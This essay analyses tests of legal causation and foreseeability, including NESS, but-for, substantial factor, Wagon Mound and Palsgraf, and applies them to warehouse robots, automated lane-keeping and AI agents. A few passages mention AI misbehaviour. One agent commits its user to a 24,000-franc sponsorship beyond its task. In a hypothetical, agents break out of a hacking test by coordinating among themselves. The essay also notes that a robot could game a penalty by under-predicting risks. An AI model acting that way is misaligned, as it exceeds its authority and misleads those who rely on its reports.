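Suppose a warehouse shelf holds up to 500 kg. Robots A and B each set down 600 kg on it at the same moment, and it collapses. Let A and B also stand for the robots' loads in kilograms, each either 0 or 600, and let F be 1 if the shelf collapses and 0 if it doesn't. Then F = 1 exactly when A + B > 500.

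Neither load is a but-for cause, because the other 600 kg would have brought the shelf down. But A = 600 is sufficient by itself, since the total exceeds 500 whatever B is. The empty set is not sufficient, because A and B could both be 0. So A's load is a direct NESS cause of the collapse, and so is B's, by the same reasoning.

In another case, three robots each set down 300 kg at the same time. Any two loads weigh 600 kg, which is more than the shelf can hold, so removing one load changes nothing, and no load is heavy enough alone. The set {A = 300, B = 300} is sufficient whatever C is, but without A it guarantees only B's 300 kg, which the shelf can hold. A's load is therefore a NESS cause, and so are the other two. The case has the same structure as *Warren v. Parkhurst*, with three robots in place of the mills.

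| Loads set down together | But-for causes | Sufficient alone | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 600 kg, B 600 kg | None | Both | Both |
| A, B and C 300 kg each | None | None | All three |
| A 600 kg, B 300 kg | A | A | A, and B in some models |

The last row is less favorable to the NESS test, since the verdict on B's load depends on how the modeler represents A's load. If A's load is a single variable with the values 0 and 600, B's load is not a NESS cause, because A = 600 is sufficient without it and B = 300 is not sufficient without A. But if A's load consists of two 300 kg pallets and the modeler gives each pallet its own variable, B's load and one of the pallets form a sufficient set that needs both. B's load then becomes a cause of the collapse, even though the weight on the shelf is the same in both models.

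Wright would count B's load in any case, because he allows us to describe the larger contribution as "at least" some amount, and A did set down at least 300 kg. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, counts the smaller contribution only in some cases. In his example, one factory releases 15 units of effluent and another releases 13, when 14 are enough to do harm. If the larger polluter could only press a switch that released all 15 units or none, Halpern would leave the intermediate amounts out of the model, and the smaller polluter would not be a cause. If the larger polluter could have released 4 units, the smaller polluter's 13 would count. This is a sensible way to choose the model's values, but it makes the verdict on the smaller polluter depend on the controls in the larger polluter's factory.

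### Two rocks and one bottle

Preemption makes the NESS test depend on the model in a more serious way. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

The simplest model has three variables: Suzy throws, Billy throws, and the bottle shatters. In its equation, the bottle shatters if either of them throws. This has the same structure as the shelf with two 600 kg loads, so both throws are NESS causes. The equation is correct for every combination of throws, but the verdict that Billy's throw is a cause is wrong. As Halpern points out, this model can't distinguish the case where Suzy's rock arrives first from the case where both rocks hit together.

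The usual repair adds two variables for the hits:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Suzy's throw is now a direct NESS cause of her rock's hitting the bottle, which is a direct NESS cause of the shattering. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so no chain leads from his throw to the shattering. Halpern considers a shorter repair, giving the bottle variable three values: intact, shattered by Suzy's rock, and shattered by Billy's. He thinks this borders on cheating because the modeler has used the values to specify whose rock shattered the bottle, which is what the test is supposed to determine.

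The same could happen on the warehouse shelf. If robot A's 600 kg brings the shelf down and robot B drops its load onto the wreckage half a second later, a model with variables only for the loads counts both robots as causes. Adding a variable for whether the shelf was still standing when each load arrived would rule out B. A trace with precise times contains that information, but the engineer has to think to include the variable.

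### What counts as sufficient

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, objects that the NESS test looks exact but never defines "sufficient". He takes an example from Wright in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea, Victoria drinks it, and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright says the poisoning was not a cause, because a sufficient set would also have to include Victoria being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking already guarantee her death, since either she is alive when the poison takes effect and it kills her, or she is already dead. He also asks where adding conditions would stop, since we might also need one stating that Victoria is not immune and another stating that nobody gave her an antidote.

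Halpern's own definition calls a set "strongly sufficient" if it guarantees the outcome in every context, and still does so when we hold fixed any other facts of the case. If we hold fixed that Victoria did not die when the poison would have killed her, the poisoning no longer guarantees her death, so it is not a cause. But Halpern notes that the definition gives an awkward result if officials would have called off an election in bad weather. No set of votes then guarantees a winner in every context, so even on a fine day the winner's victory has no cause. He suggests limiting the contexts under consideration.

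Beckers gives another counterexample to Halpern's test. A trainee assassin is supposed to shoot a victim, and a supervisor will shoot if the trainee does not. The trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor fires. Her shot is a but-for cause of the death, but the test does not count it as a cause. The victim dies in every context, whoever shoots, so the empty set is sufficient for the death and the shot is not a necessary part of any sufficient set.

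Beckers's own definition avoids both problems because it fixes the context and takes the equations one at a time. In a suitable model of the tea, Victoria dies if the poison kills her or the bullet does, and the poison kills her only if she is still alive when it takes effect. Halpern's argument that she dies either way combines these two equations, but taken separately they give no chain from the poisoning to the death. Conditions such as the absence of immunity or an antidote need to be listed only if the modeler included variables for them, and everything else belongs to the context. Beckers accepts that an equation mentions only a few of the conditions that a complete causal law would contain. The definition gives "sufficient" an exact meaning, but only within a given model.

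Fumerton and Kress raise another objection to the test. In an example that Wright discusses, a ship cannot reach port because a negligently built bridge has collapsed across the channel, and another bridge further up has collapsed too. Wright says the upper bridge did not cause the delay because the ship never got there. Fumerton and Kress answer that the upper bridge blocks the only channel and the ship is below it, and that these facts, with the laws of nature, entail that the ship will not arrive. So the upper bridge belongs to a set of conditions that is lawfully sufficient for the delay. Wright can exclude it by requiring causal sufficiency, but then he is explaining causation in terms of causal laws, which looks circular.

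The charge of circularity is serious for anyone who, like Wright, hopes to explain what causation is, but it matters less to a court or an engineer. A causal model starts from equations that already have a direction, and investigators can test those equations by experiment without first deciding what caused a particular accident. Fumerton and Kress concede that an account that takes causal sufficiency for granted could still be valuable to lawyers. In the bridge example, however, someone still has to model the ship's progress up the channel, because an equation that makes the ship late if either bridge is down would count both bridges as causes.

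Their other main objection is that the NESS test can fail when the outcome depends on chance. Jones plants a bomb in a house, to be set off by the decay of a radioactive element. It could have lain there for a thousand years, but it explodes after five minutes. Nothing that happened beforehand guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb belonged to no sufficient set and was not a NESS cause. The but-for test correctly counts it as a cause, but fails if a neighbour's ordinary time bomb would have destroyed the house ten minutes later. A modeler can avoid the difficulty by treating the moment of decay as part of the context. This sidesteps the philosophical problem, but it may be enough for an investigator asking why a robot skidded into a rack, because by then the slip of the wheels is a recorded fact.

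Fumerton and Kress also point out how many causes the test admits. In their example, a railway switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide. His failure was sufficient only because nobody else stepped in, so the set of sufficient conditions must include the fact that Bill Gates was not watching the switchman, and that fact is then a NESS cause too. They don't regard this as a fatal problem, since a court considers only breaches, and Gates had no duty to be there. The engineer's rule "do not cause injury to a person" has no such restriction. Under the NESS test, every idle robot that could have blocked a runaway pallet is a cause of the resulting injury, provided the model has a variable for that robot.

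### When not throwing is a cause

Beckers finds a fault in the NESS test that better modeling does not fix. It appears even in a model that keeps the variables for the hits, when Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock shatters the bottle. Suzy's not throwing is a direct NESS cause of her rock's not hitting. Her rock's not hitting and Billy's throw are together sufficient for Billy's rock to hit, but Billy's throw alone is not, because Suzy's rock might have hit first. Billy's hit then shatters the bottle. Under the NESS test, this chain makes Suzy's not throwing a cause of the shattering, even though the bottle would also have broken if she had thrown.

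Beckers calls this result unacceptable, and it could easily arise with robots. Suppose a ladder juts into an aisle that robots A and B are both about to enter. A waits, and B drives in and knocks the ladder over. If A had gone first, it would have hit the ladder and B would have stopped. The equations are the same as in the bottle example, so a program that applied the NESS test would report A's waiting as a cause of the accident.

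The repair is the counterfactual NESS definition, which compares routes from cause to effect. An event is a cause if it meets two conditions:

- It is a NESS cause of the outcome along some path of variables.
- For some alternative to the event, that alternative would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path, or along any path made up only of variables from it.

When Suzy doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit and Billy's does, so her not throwing leads to the shattering through two variables, one for each rock's hit. Had she thrown, her throw would have led to the shattering through the variable for her own hit alone. That shorter path lies within the longer one, so her not throwing is no longer a cause. When she does throw, her throw acts through the variable for her own hit. The path from not throwing to the shattering would also have required the variable for Billy's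 hit, which is not on the path from her throw, so her throw still counts as a cause.

The definition also handles harms that somebody avoids. Suppose a robot rolls towards a worker, who steps aside because of it and is unhurt. Under the plain NESS test, the robot's approach caused her to step aside, which caused her to be unhurt, so the approach caused her to be unhurt. Beckers uses equations of this form to show that a NESS cause need not make any difference to whether its effect occurs. On the counterfactual version, the approach is not a cause, because she would have been unhurt by a more direct route if the robot had stayed away. The verdict still depends on which variables we use, and the definition does not settle that choice. If we leave out the variables for the hits, the counterfactual version makes both throwers causes again.

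### The substantial-factor test

Wright admits that jurors, judges and even law professors can't be expected to apply the NESS test in its technical form. He proposes three questions for juries instead. Was the conduct necessary for the injury? If not, was it sufficient independently of any competing cause? If not, was it still a relevant part, however small, of a completed causal story of the injury? Only the last question covers the twenty-six mills, and the answer depends heavily on what the jury thinks makes a story complete.

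Jane Stapleton, another scholar of tort law, suggests a simpler procedure, in which we remove other factors one by one until the harm would only just still happen, and then remove the defendant's conduct. If the harm now disappears, the conduct played a part. With three 300 kg loads on the shelf, we remove C and the shelf still falls, then remove A and it holds, so A played a part. A program could do this easily. Wright objects that the procedure doesn't reliably distinguish actual causes from preempted ones. If we apply it mechanically to the fires an hour apart, we remove the noon fire and the later fire burns the house, then remove the later fire and the house survives. The later fire therefore counts as a cause, even though it actually reached only ashes.

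Many American courts used a less exact test, asking whether the conduct was a substantial factor in producing the harm and leaving the trier of fact to decide what "substantial" meant. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, traces the phrase to an article by Jeremiah Smith in the *Harvard Law Review*. Smith accepted the but-for test for factual cause and meant the phrase to replace foreseeability as the test for proximate cause. The first Restatement of Torts (1934) then used it for both. Its list of considerations included the number of other contributing factors, the lapse of time, and whether it seemed "highly extraordinary" in hindsight that the conduct had led to the harm. The American Law Institute moved the last of these to another section in 1948, reasoning that conduct can cause harm even through a freakish series of events.

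The first and second Restatements also limited, in nearly identical words, what could count as a substantial factor. Negligence did not qualify if the harm would have happened without it, except when two "actively operating" forces were each sufficient. Wright shows how narrow this exception is with a chain built to hold 200 pounds. Bob lets a link rust until it can hold only 150, and Carol, who knows the original limit but not about the rust, hangs 220 pounds on it. The chain would have broken under 220 pounds even without the rust, and the rusted chain would have broken under the permitted 200 even without Carol's extra 20, so neither breach is a but-for cause. Rust is not an active force, so the exception doesn't apply, and under the Restatements' rule neither Bob nor Carol caused the chain to break.

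The phrase "substantial factor" alone would let a jury reach the sensible answer in all these cases: the merged fires were substantial factors, the fire that came too late was not, and Bob and Carol both contributed. But the phrase would fit the opposite answers equally well. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the California Supreme Court approved an instruction that defined a legal cause of an injury as a cause that is a substantial factor in bringing it about. This is circular, since it defines a cause as a kind of cause. Wright adds that the case, about a child who drowned, did not involve competing sufficient causes, because each act of negligence was a but-for cause of the death. An engineer could not turn the phrase "substantial factor" into a program without replacing it with something else.

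### The return to but-for in Massachusetts

The relevant volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, published in 2010, drops the phrase "substantial factor." Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule for factual cause. Section 27 makes an exception when each of several acts would have been a factual cause of the harm on its own, as with the merged fires or the two 600 kg loads. Three loads of 300 kg don't fit that wording, because none would have brought the shelf down alone. The official commentary covers them by treating conduct as a factual cause if it was insufficient by itself but necessary to a sufficient set, which is essentially the NESS test without the name.

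Weigand, a defence lawyer, objects to this commentary. He argues that responsibility requires the defendant's own conduct to have made the difference, and that the notion of a causal set lets courts hold people liable when their conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient. He would handle the hard cases with rules about people who act together or at the same time. But those rules would still need a reason to count each of three robots that were not coordinating, and it is hard to see what that reason could be except that each load was part of what brought the shelf down.

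Weigand later argued for the defendants in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021). A patient had died after two medical providers failed to diagnose blood clots in her lungs. Clausen Miller's *Change of Course* recounts that the jury found one provider negligent in the diagnosis and the other negligent in supervising the first, but decided that neither failure had caused the harm. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already months old and that an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference. The plaintiffs argued on appeal that the judge should have instructed the jury on the substantial-factor test.

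A divided court rejected the argument and made the but-for test the standard in most negligence cases, including those with several alleged causes. An accident can have many but-for causes, so having two defendants is no reason to abandon the test. The dispute in *Doull* was about whether prompt treatment would have saved the patient, not about overdetermination. A jury that asked only whether the delay was "substantial" might never have considered that question.

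However, Creedon and Gazda (2021), in *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*, note that the court kept the substantial-factor test for toxic torts, which are claims over exposure to harmful substances such as asbestos. According to a summary on JD Supra, it did so because it is difficult in these cases to establish which exposures were necessary for the disease. The court left open the possibility of replacing the test in these cases too.

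The state's jury instruction *Premises Liability* (2024) covers the merged fires with an exception to the but-for test. The exception applies when each competing cause is sufficient without the other and each is operating at the time of the harm. The timing requirement matters because, under the instruction, it is enough if the defendant's conduct was "capable of causing" the harm, and a fire that arrives an hour late is still capable of burning down a house. Two 600 kg loads satisfy the exception, but three 300 kg loads do not, because each would have been harmless on its own. A jury that followed the wording strictly would therefore find that nobody caused the collapse.

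### Twenty people and a bus

A few weeks before *Doull*, an English case raised the same problem on a much larger scale. *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), decided by the UK Supreme Court, concerned businesses that had closed during the COVID-19 pandemic and claimed on their insurance. Some policies covered losses resulting from cases of an infectious disease within a certain distance of the premises, such as 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same national restrictions without the cases near any particular shop. They were right on a but-for test, but the same argument applied to every such shop in the country, so under that test no local outbreak caused a closure.

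The court did not accept this. The blog post *The law of causation* recounts that the judges considered two hunters who shoot a hiker at the same moment, either bullet being fatal, and then a harder example from Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be strange to conclude that none of the twenty had any part in it. The court reasoned similarly that the government had responded to all the cases of the disease together, so each case was a cause of the restrictions. The NESS test also counts each person's push as a cause of the bus's fall, because each was a necessary part of a set of thirteen that would have been enough.

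The judges were interpreting businesses' insurance contracts to decide what they covered. A court that accepts a single infection as one of many thousands of causes for that purpose might hesitate to make someone pay damages for an equally small contribution to an accident.

The NESS test cannot express that hesitation, because it makes each event either a cause or not a cause. Halpern describes a measure, which he developed with Hana Chockler, that assigns each cause a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause alone. For one of the twenty people at the bus, seven others would have to stop pushing, so the degree is 1/8. It is 1/2 for each of the two 600 kg loads and for each of the three 300 kg loads. In this form the measure counts changes and ignores their size. Halpern mentions variants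 that weight the variables, but someone would have to choose the weights.

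## Foreseeability

The tests of factual cause identify far more causes than any court wants to impose liability for. The robot's crate is a but-for cause of the ambulance crash, and every idle robot that could have blocked a runaway pallet is a NESS cause of the injury. Courts therefore need a limit, and the best known is the foreseeability test, which makes people liable only for harms that a reasonable person in their position could have foreseen. Owen, in *Figuring Foreseeability*, quotes an English judge, Baron Pollock, who gave the same rule in 1850. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two usual justifications: it is unfair to make people pay for harms they could not foresee, and the threat of liability can't deter them from causing such harms.

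Courts apply the test without arithmetic, but a formula shows what it leaves open. Let K be a kind of harm. K is foreseeable if

P(K | what a reasonable person would have known at the time) ≥ θ,

where θ is the lowest likelihood that counts. Somebody has to decide whose knowledge to use, as of what moment, how to describe K, and how high to set θ. Zipursky, in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, reports that the Restatement (Third) prefers the rival scope-of-risk test partly for this reason. It complains of "uncertainty about what must be foreseen, by whom, and at what time."

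### From *Polemis* to *The Wagon Mound*

English law once gave foreseeability a smaller role. In *Re Polemis* (1921), stevedores let a plank fall into a ship's hold, where petrol vapour had collected from leaking tins. The plank struck a spark, and the fire destroyed the ship. The arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, though a falling plank might well do some damage. The Court of Appeal held the charterers, who were responsible for the stevedores, liable for the loss of the ship. It reasoned that foreseeability helps decide whether an act was careless, but that a careless actor is liable for all the direct consequences.

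The Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Australia, rejected that view in *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961). A ship's crew had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways, which it did, and under *Polemis* that was enough to make them liable for the fire. The Privy Council thought it unjust to hold them liable for a serious fire they could not have foreseen just because some minor damage was foreseeable. It held that defendants are liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

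The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire then brought their own case, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), and won. The trial judge heard different evidence and found that a ship's engineer would have regarded a fire as possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council held that this was enough, because the risk was real and stopping the spill would have cost nothing. Lord Reid suggested that the evidence had changed because the wharf's owners, in the first case, could hardly argue that a fire was foreseeable when their own men had gone on welding above the oil.

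So θ is lower when precautions are easier to take. The Restatement (Third) uses the same idea in its definition of negligence, which Zipursky explains follows Judge Learned Hand's formula. Under this formula, failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L. The threshold for P is therefore B/L, which is close to zero if closing a valve would have prevented the harm.

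### Two opinions in *Palsgraf*

The best-known American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Two railway guards helped a man board a moving train and knocked a package wrapped in newspaper out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock toppled scales at the other end of the platform onto Helen Palsgraf. She won at trial, but New York's highest court ruled against her four to three.

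Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that the guards might have wronged the man carrying the package, but nothing about the package warned of danger to someone standing so far away. For Cardozo, negligence is a wrong to a particular person, and "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." The guards had breached no duty to Palsgraf, so the majority did not decide the question of proximate cause.

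Judge William Andrews replied in dissent that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. A careless act wrongs anyone it injures, including people outside the expected danger zone. Liability must still stop somewhere, and Andrews thought the law drew that line by "practical politics" and a rough sense of justice. He would have considered how directly the act led to the injury, how far apart they were in time and space, and whether a prudent person could have foreseen the result.

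Andrews added that, given the explosion, it took no great foresight to predict an injury to someone on the platform. This changes the information in the formula. The chance of injuring Palsgraf was practically nil to a guard looking at a newspaper parcel, but considerable to someone who knew that fireworks had just gone off beneath the train.

### How broadly to describe the harm

After *The Wagon Mound*, courts had to decide what counts as a "kind" of damage. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside, and it fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporized and exploded, badly burning one of them. It was foreseeable that a child would be burned by a lamp, but the explosion was not foreseeable. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were a foreseeable kind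 of damage, even though they happened in an unexpected way.

The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result a year later in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten salts at about 800°C. Nobody then knew that such heat would make the cover release water. The water turned to steam, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. His lawyers argued that, as in *Hughes*, the accident was only a variant of a foreseeable one, in this case a splash. The court held that the eruption was a different kind of accident.

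The description "burns from a lamp" covers the explosion in *Hughes*, and "burns from the hot liquid" would have covered the eruption in *Doughty*. If the House of Lords had asked whether "burns from a paraffin explosion" were foreseeable, the boy would have lost. Neither the facts nor the word "kind" determined which description to use.

The difficulty follows from the mathematics of probability. If every event that fits description K₁ also fits K₂, then P(K₁) can't exceed P(K₂), so adding detail never makes a harm more foreseeable and usually makes it less so. Suppose that θ is 1 in 1,000 and that a crate left in the dark aisle for an evening carries these risks:

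| Description of the accident | Assumed chance | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is hurt | 1 in 50 | Yes |
| Someone trips and is hurt | 1 in 60 | Yes |
| Someone trips and breaks a wrist | 1 in 2,000 | No |
| Someone reading a scanner trips and breaks a wrist | 1 in 10,000 | No |

All four rows describe the same fall. An engineer and the injured worker could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the injury was foreseeable.

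A more detailed description of the harm makes it less foreseeable, but makes more things count as its causes under the but-for test. A claimant therefore does best by describing the harm narrowly for factual cause and broadly for foreseeability. A specification could at least require the same description for both.

American courts face the same problem. Owen cites two cases about petrol cans without childproof caps. A Maryland court held that the danger to children was unforeseeable as a matter of law, because a label warned people not to store the can in living areas. A Wisconsin court thought it foreseeable that curious children might taste the petrol, or pour it out while playing at "gas station". Lawyers usually argue such points by comparing the case with earlier decisions, because the test has no rule for choosing the description.

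### Does the test ask about fault twice?

Michael Moore, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, objects that the test is redundant because a court has already found the defendant at fault by the time it reaches proximate cause. That finding means the defendant intended a harm, foresaw it, or unreasonably failed to foresee it, and in each case the harm was foreseeable.

*The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* provides an answer, because the two questions there concerned different harms. The first was about the fouled slipways, which made the spill careless, and the second was about the fire. Moore accepts that the foreseeability test serves a purpose in such cases but thinks it serves it badly. He thinks the court should instead apply the scope-of-risk test and ask whether the harm that occurred is of the type that made the conduct wrongful.

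Owen's account of blame is probably the best reply to this second point. Owen argues that we can't meaningfully blame a person for a choice unless she could have understood beforehand that it might lead to the kind of harm that resulted. This is a reason to ask whether she could have foreseen the actual harm, whatever else made her conduct wrong. The redundancy objection also depends on an earlier finding of fault. The engineer's rule doesn't require one, so adding "foreseeable" to it would raise the question of foreseeability for the first time.

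Courts make one large exception to the test. Under the thin-skull rule, a defendant who injures someone unusually fragile is liable for the full injury, however rare the condition. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn triggered cancer in tissue already prone to it, and he died. The employer argued that *The Wagon Mound* had abolished the rule. The judge disagreed and asked only whether the burn was foreseeable.

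If the worker who trips over the crate has brittle bones, the fall must be foreseeable for liability, but the number of fractures need not be. A program could apply this rule if it recorded the initial injury separately from its consequences. The rule covers conditions that the victim already had. It is hard to say why a precancerous lip counts as such a condition but the petrol vapour in the ship's hold in *Polemis* does not. If the vapour counted, *Polemis* would still be good law.

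### A careful driver in numbers

Regulators have already written foreseeability into a rule for machines. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use them on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation adds two qualifications to the engineer's rule by requiring that an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable."

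The regulation defines more than thirty terms but not "reasonably foreseeable". Its guidance concentrates on three dangerous events on a motorway: another car cuts in, the car ahead suddenly leaves the lane, or the car ahead brakes hard. A collision in one of these situations counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would have avoided it. This is a but-for test with a fixed baseline, since it reruns the same scene with the simulated driver in place of the system.

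There are two such drivers, and both avoid collisions only by braking. These are their main settings when another car cuts in:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a warning | The other car's centre is 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The two cars' positions and speeds indicate a risk of collision |
| Time to assess the risk | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
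| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 6 m/s² |
| Manner of braking | Full force after 0.6 s | In proportion to the risk |

Model 2 treats 4 m/s² as comfortable braking and goes beyond that only when the gap becomes critical.

The two drivers can disagree. Suppose a car with the system is travelling at 60 km/h. Another car, 18 metres ahead in the next lane and travelling at 30 km/h, begins to move into its lane at a steady 1 m/s. The 18-metre gap is closing at 8.33 m/s.

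- Model 1 waits 0.375 seconds for the other car to drift far enough, then takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 to start braking. The gap shrinks by 12.7 metres in that time and would shrink by another 7 during braking. Model 1 needs about 19.7 metres, so it hits the other car.
- Model 2 starts braking after 0.75 seconds, when it has lost 6.3 metres. Even comfortable braking then takes only about 10 more. It needs roughly 16.2 metres, so it misses.

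The same collision is therefore unpreventable under Model 1 and preventable under Model 2, and the regulation allows guidance from either. The verdict can now be computed from numbers, but it still depends on which model is used.

For cars that cut in, the regulation also has a formula. The system must avoid the collision if the time left before impact, measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, is more than

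v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the closing speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second for a delay of 0.35 seconds, less than half the delay of either model driver. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The duty applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and the other car keeps a steady speed.

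These provisions settle most of what the legal test leaves open. The foresight that counts is the model driver's, a drift of 0.375 metres can fix the moment at which it is assessed, and the harm is simply a collision. No threshold θ is needed, because nobody has to estimate how likely a cut-in was. But the numbers cover only situations that the drafters foresaw. For other situations, the drafters accept that a system may not always avoid a collision, and they rely on the manufacturer to satisfy an approval authority that the system is free of "unreasonable" risk.

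The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records, which list amendments notified as recently as January 2026. Its original speed limit was 60 km/h. The same UN forum adopted a separate regulation for fully driverless cars in June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the newer regulation is built around a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe enough. A safety case can cover many more situations than a model driver can, but somebody has to judge the argument.

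The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, deals more directly with foreseeability. It lists the assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how quickly a car alongside might swerve, but whoever applies the standard chooses the values. A manufacturer that assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 7 m/s², the figure used in Model 2 of the UN regulation, in effect treats harder braking as unforeseeable.

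### The machine's own predictions

Many AI systems estimate risks as they run, and these estimates could replace the imaginary reasonable person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using the estimates as evidence of what a system's developer should have foreseen. If the robot logged a 3% risk that someone would trip over the crate, the company can hardly call the fall unforeseeable. The paper compares the developer to a drug company whose own clinical data predicted a side effect.

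A logged estimate includes a time and a probability, which is more than a court usually gets. It also has a category, such as "trip hazard" or "injury", and whoever designed the categories has chosen the level of description. Mukherjee and Chang would count a second kind of foresight, the knowledge contained in a model's training data. This seems much too broad, because a large part of the internet probably includes accounts of nearly every sort of accident, so nearly everything would be foreseeable to a language model trained on it.

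A system's estimates can also be badly wrong. Mukherjee and Chang discuss an October 2023 accident in which a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian, who ended up pinned beneath it. Its sensors had tracked her, but the software misclassified the collision and began a routine manoeuvre to pull over. Someone relying on the software's classification would not have expected further injury. A careful human driver who had just hit someone would have stayed put and looked under the car.

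If logged predictions create liability, a company can reduce its exposure by not making them, or by tuning the system to report low risks. The same problem could arise in training. If a robot is penalized only for harms it predicted, it could improve its score by predicting fewer of them, without changing where it leaves its crates.

The law has a partial remedy. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Mukherjee and Chang cite, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Judge Hand held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, failing to predict can be careless. But a court must then decide what a reasonable system would have predicted, and it can't determine that from the log. A specification might name a separate reference predictor and judge every robot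 by that predictor's output, much as the UN regulation uses a model driver as the standard for every car. The robot's maker would then gain nothing by limiting what its own system can predict.

### AI failures as a class

A developer often knows that an AI agent will make mistakes but can't predict which ones. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal that courts should therefore assess foreseeability at a general level. Alignment failures, in which a system does something its makers or users did not want, would be foreseeable as a class even if no one could have predicted the particular failure.

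Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but doubts that it can divide responsibility among several people. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The developer could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions, and arguably so could the user, so we cannot decide from foreseeability alone which of them should pay. Yao would look in the interaction record for the point where the agent departed from its assigned task.

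Yao also worries that proximate cause becomes a fiction if nobody could foresee the specific mechanism of a harm. In *Hughes*, the House of Lords did not require anyone to foresee the explosion, which suggests that this worry is overstated. But the class can be too wide. "The agent does something unwanted" covers both a rude email and a burned-down warehouse, and a test that treats both as foreseeable sets no limit.

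Suppose a developer tests its AI agents' hacking skills, the agents break into another company's computers, and the company sues the developer. The harm looks easy to foresee if it is described as "agents set to work on hacking tasks break into a computer outside the test". It looks much less so if the description adds that the agents found a way to exchange messages and divided the work among themselves. Under AB 316, a California statute that Yao describes, the developer couldn't use the agents' autonomy alone as a defence. It could still argue that this kind of attack was unforeseeable, and the court would then have to decide what kind of attack it was.

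## The scope-of-risk test

A harm can be easy to foresee and still be unrelated to the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. In a standard example, someone leaves a small can of nitroglycerin where children play. A child knocks it over, and it lands on her foot and cuts her toe but doesn't explode. Anyone could have foreseen that a child might knock over the can, but leaving it there was careless because of the danger of an explosion, which played no part in her injury.

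The scope-of-risk test excludes the cut toe. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, in the final wording quoted by Reynolds and Scales (2010), limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (wrongful under tort law). A court applying the section first identifies the possible harms that made the conduct wrongful, then checks whether the actual harm is among them.

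In the Restatement's illustration, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because she might have shot someone, so he isn't liable for the toe. The illustration specifies that the gun was neither heavy nor unwieldy, since otherwise the danger of dropping it could have been a second reason not to hand it over.

As Zipursky points out, a child dropping a gun is foreseeable, so the two tests disagree about this case. In negligence, though, any harm within the scope of the risk is also foreseeable, because a risk that nobody could foresee doesn't make conduct negligent.

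Stapleton, in *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, thinks the shotgun is a bad illustration because the but-for test already excludes the toe. The hunter's mistake was that the gun was loaded, and an unloaded gun would also have broken the toe. By the same reasoning, a can of water would have cut the other child's toe. But the but-for result depends on the baseline. A careful owner of nitroglycerin would have locked the can away instead of filling it with water, and then the toe would have been safe. The scope-of-risk test gives the same answer on either baseline, which is useful when people can't agree on one.

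### A falling tree and a falling lamp

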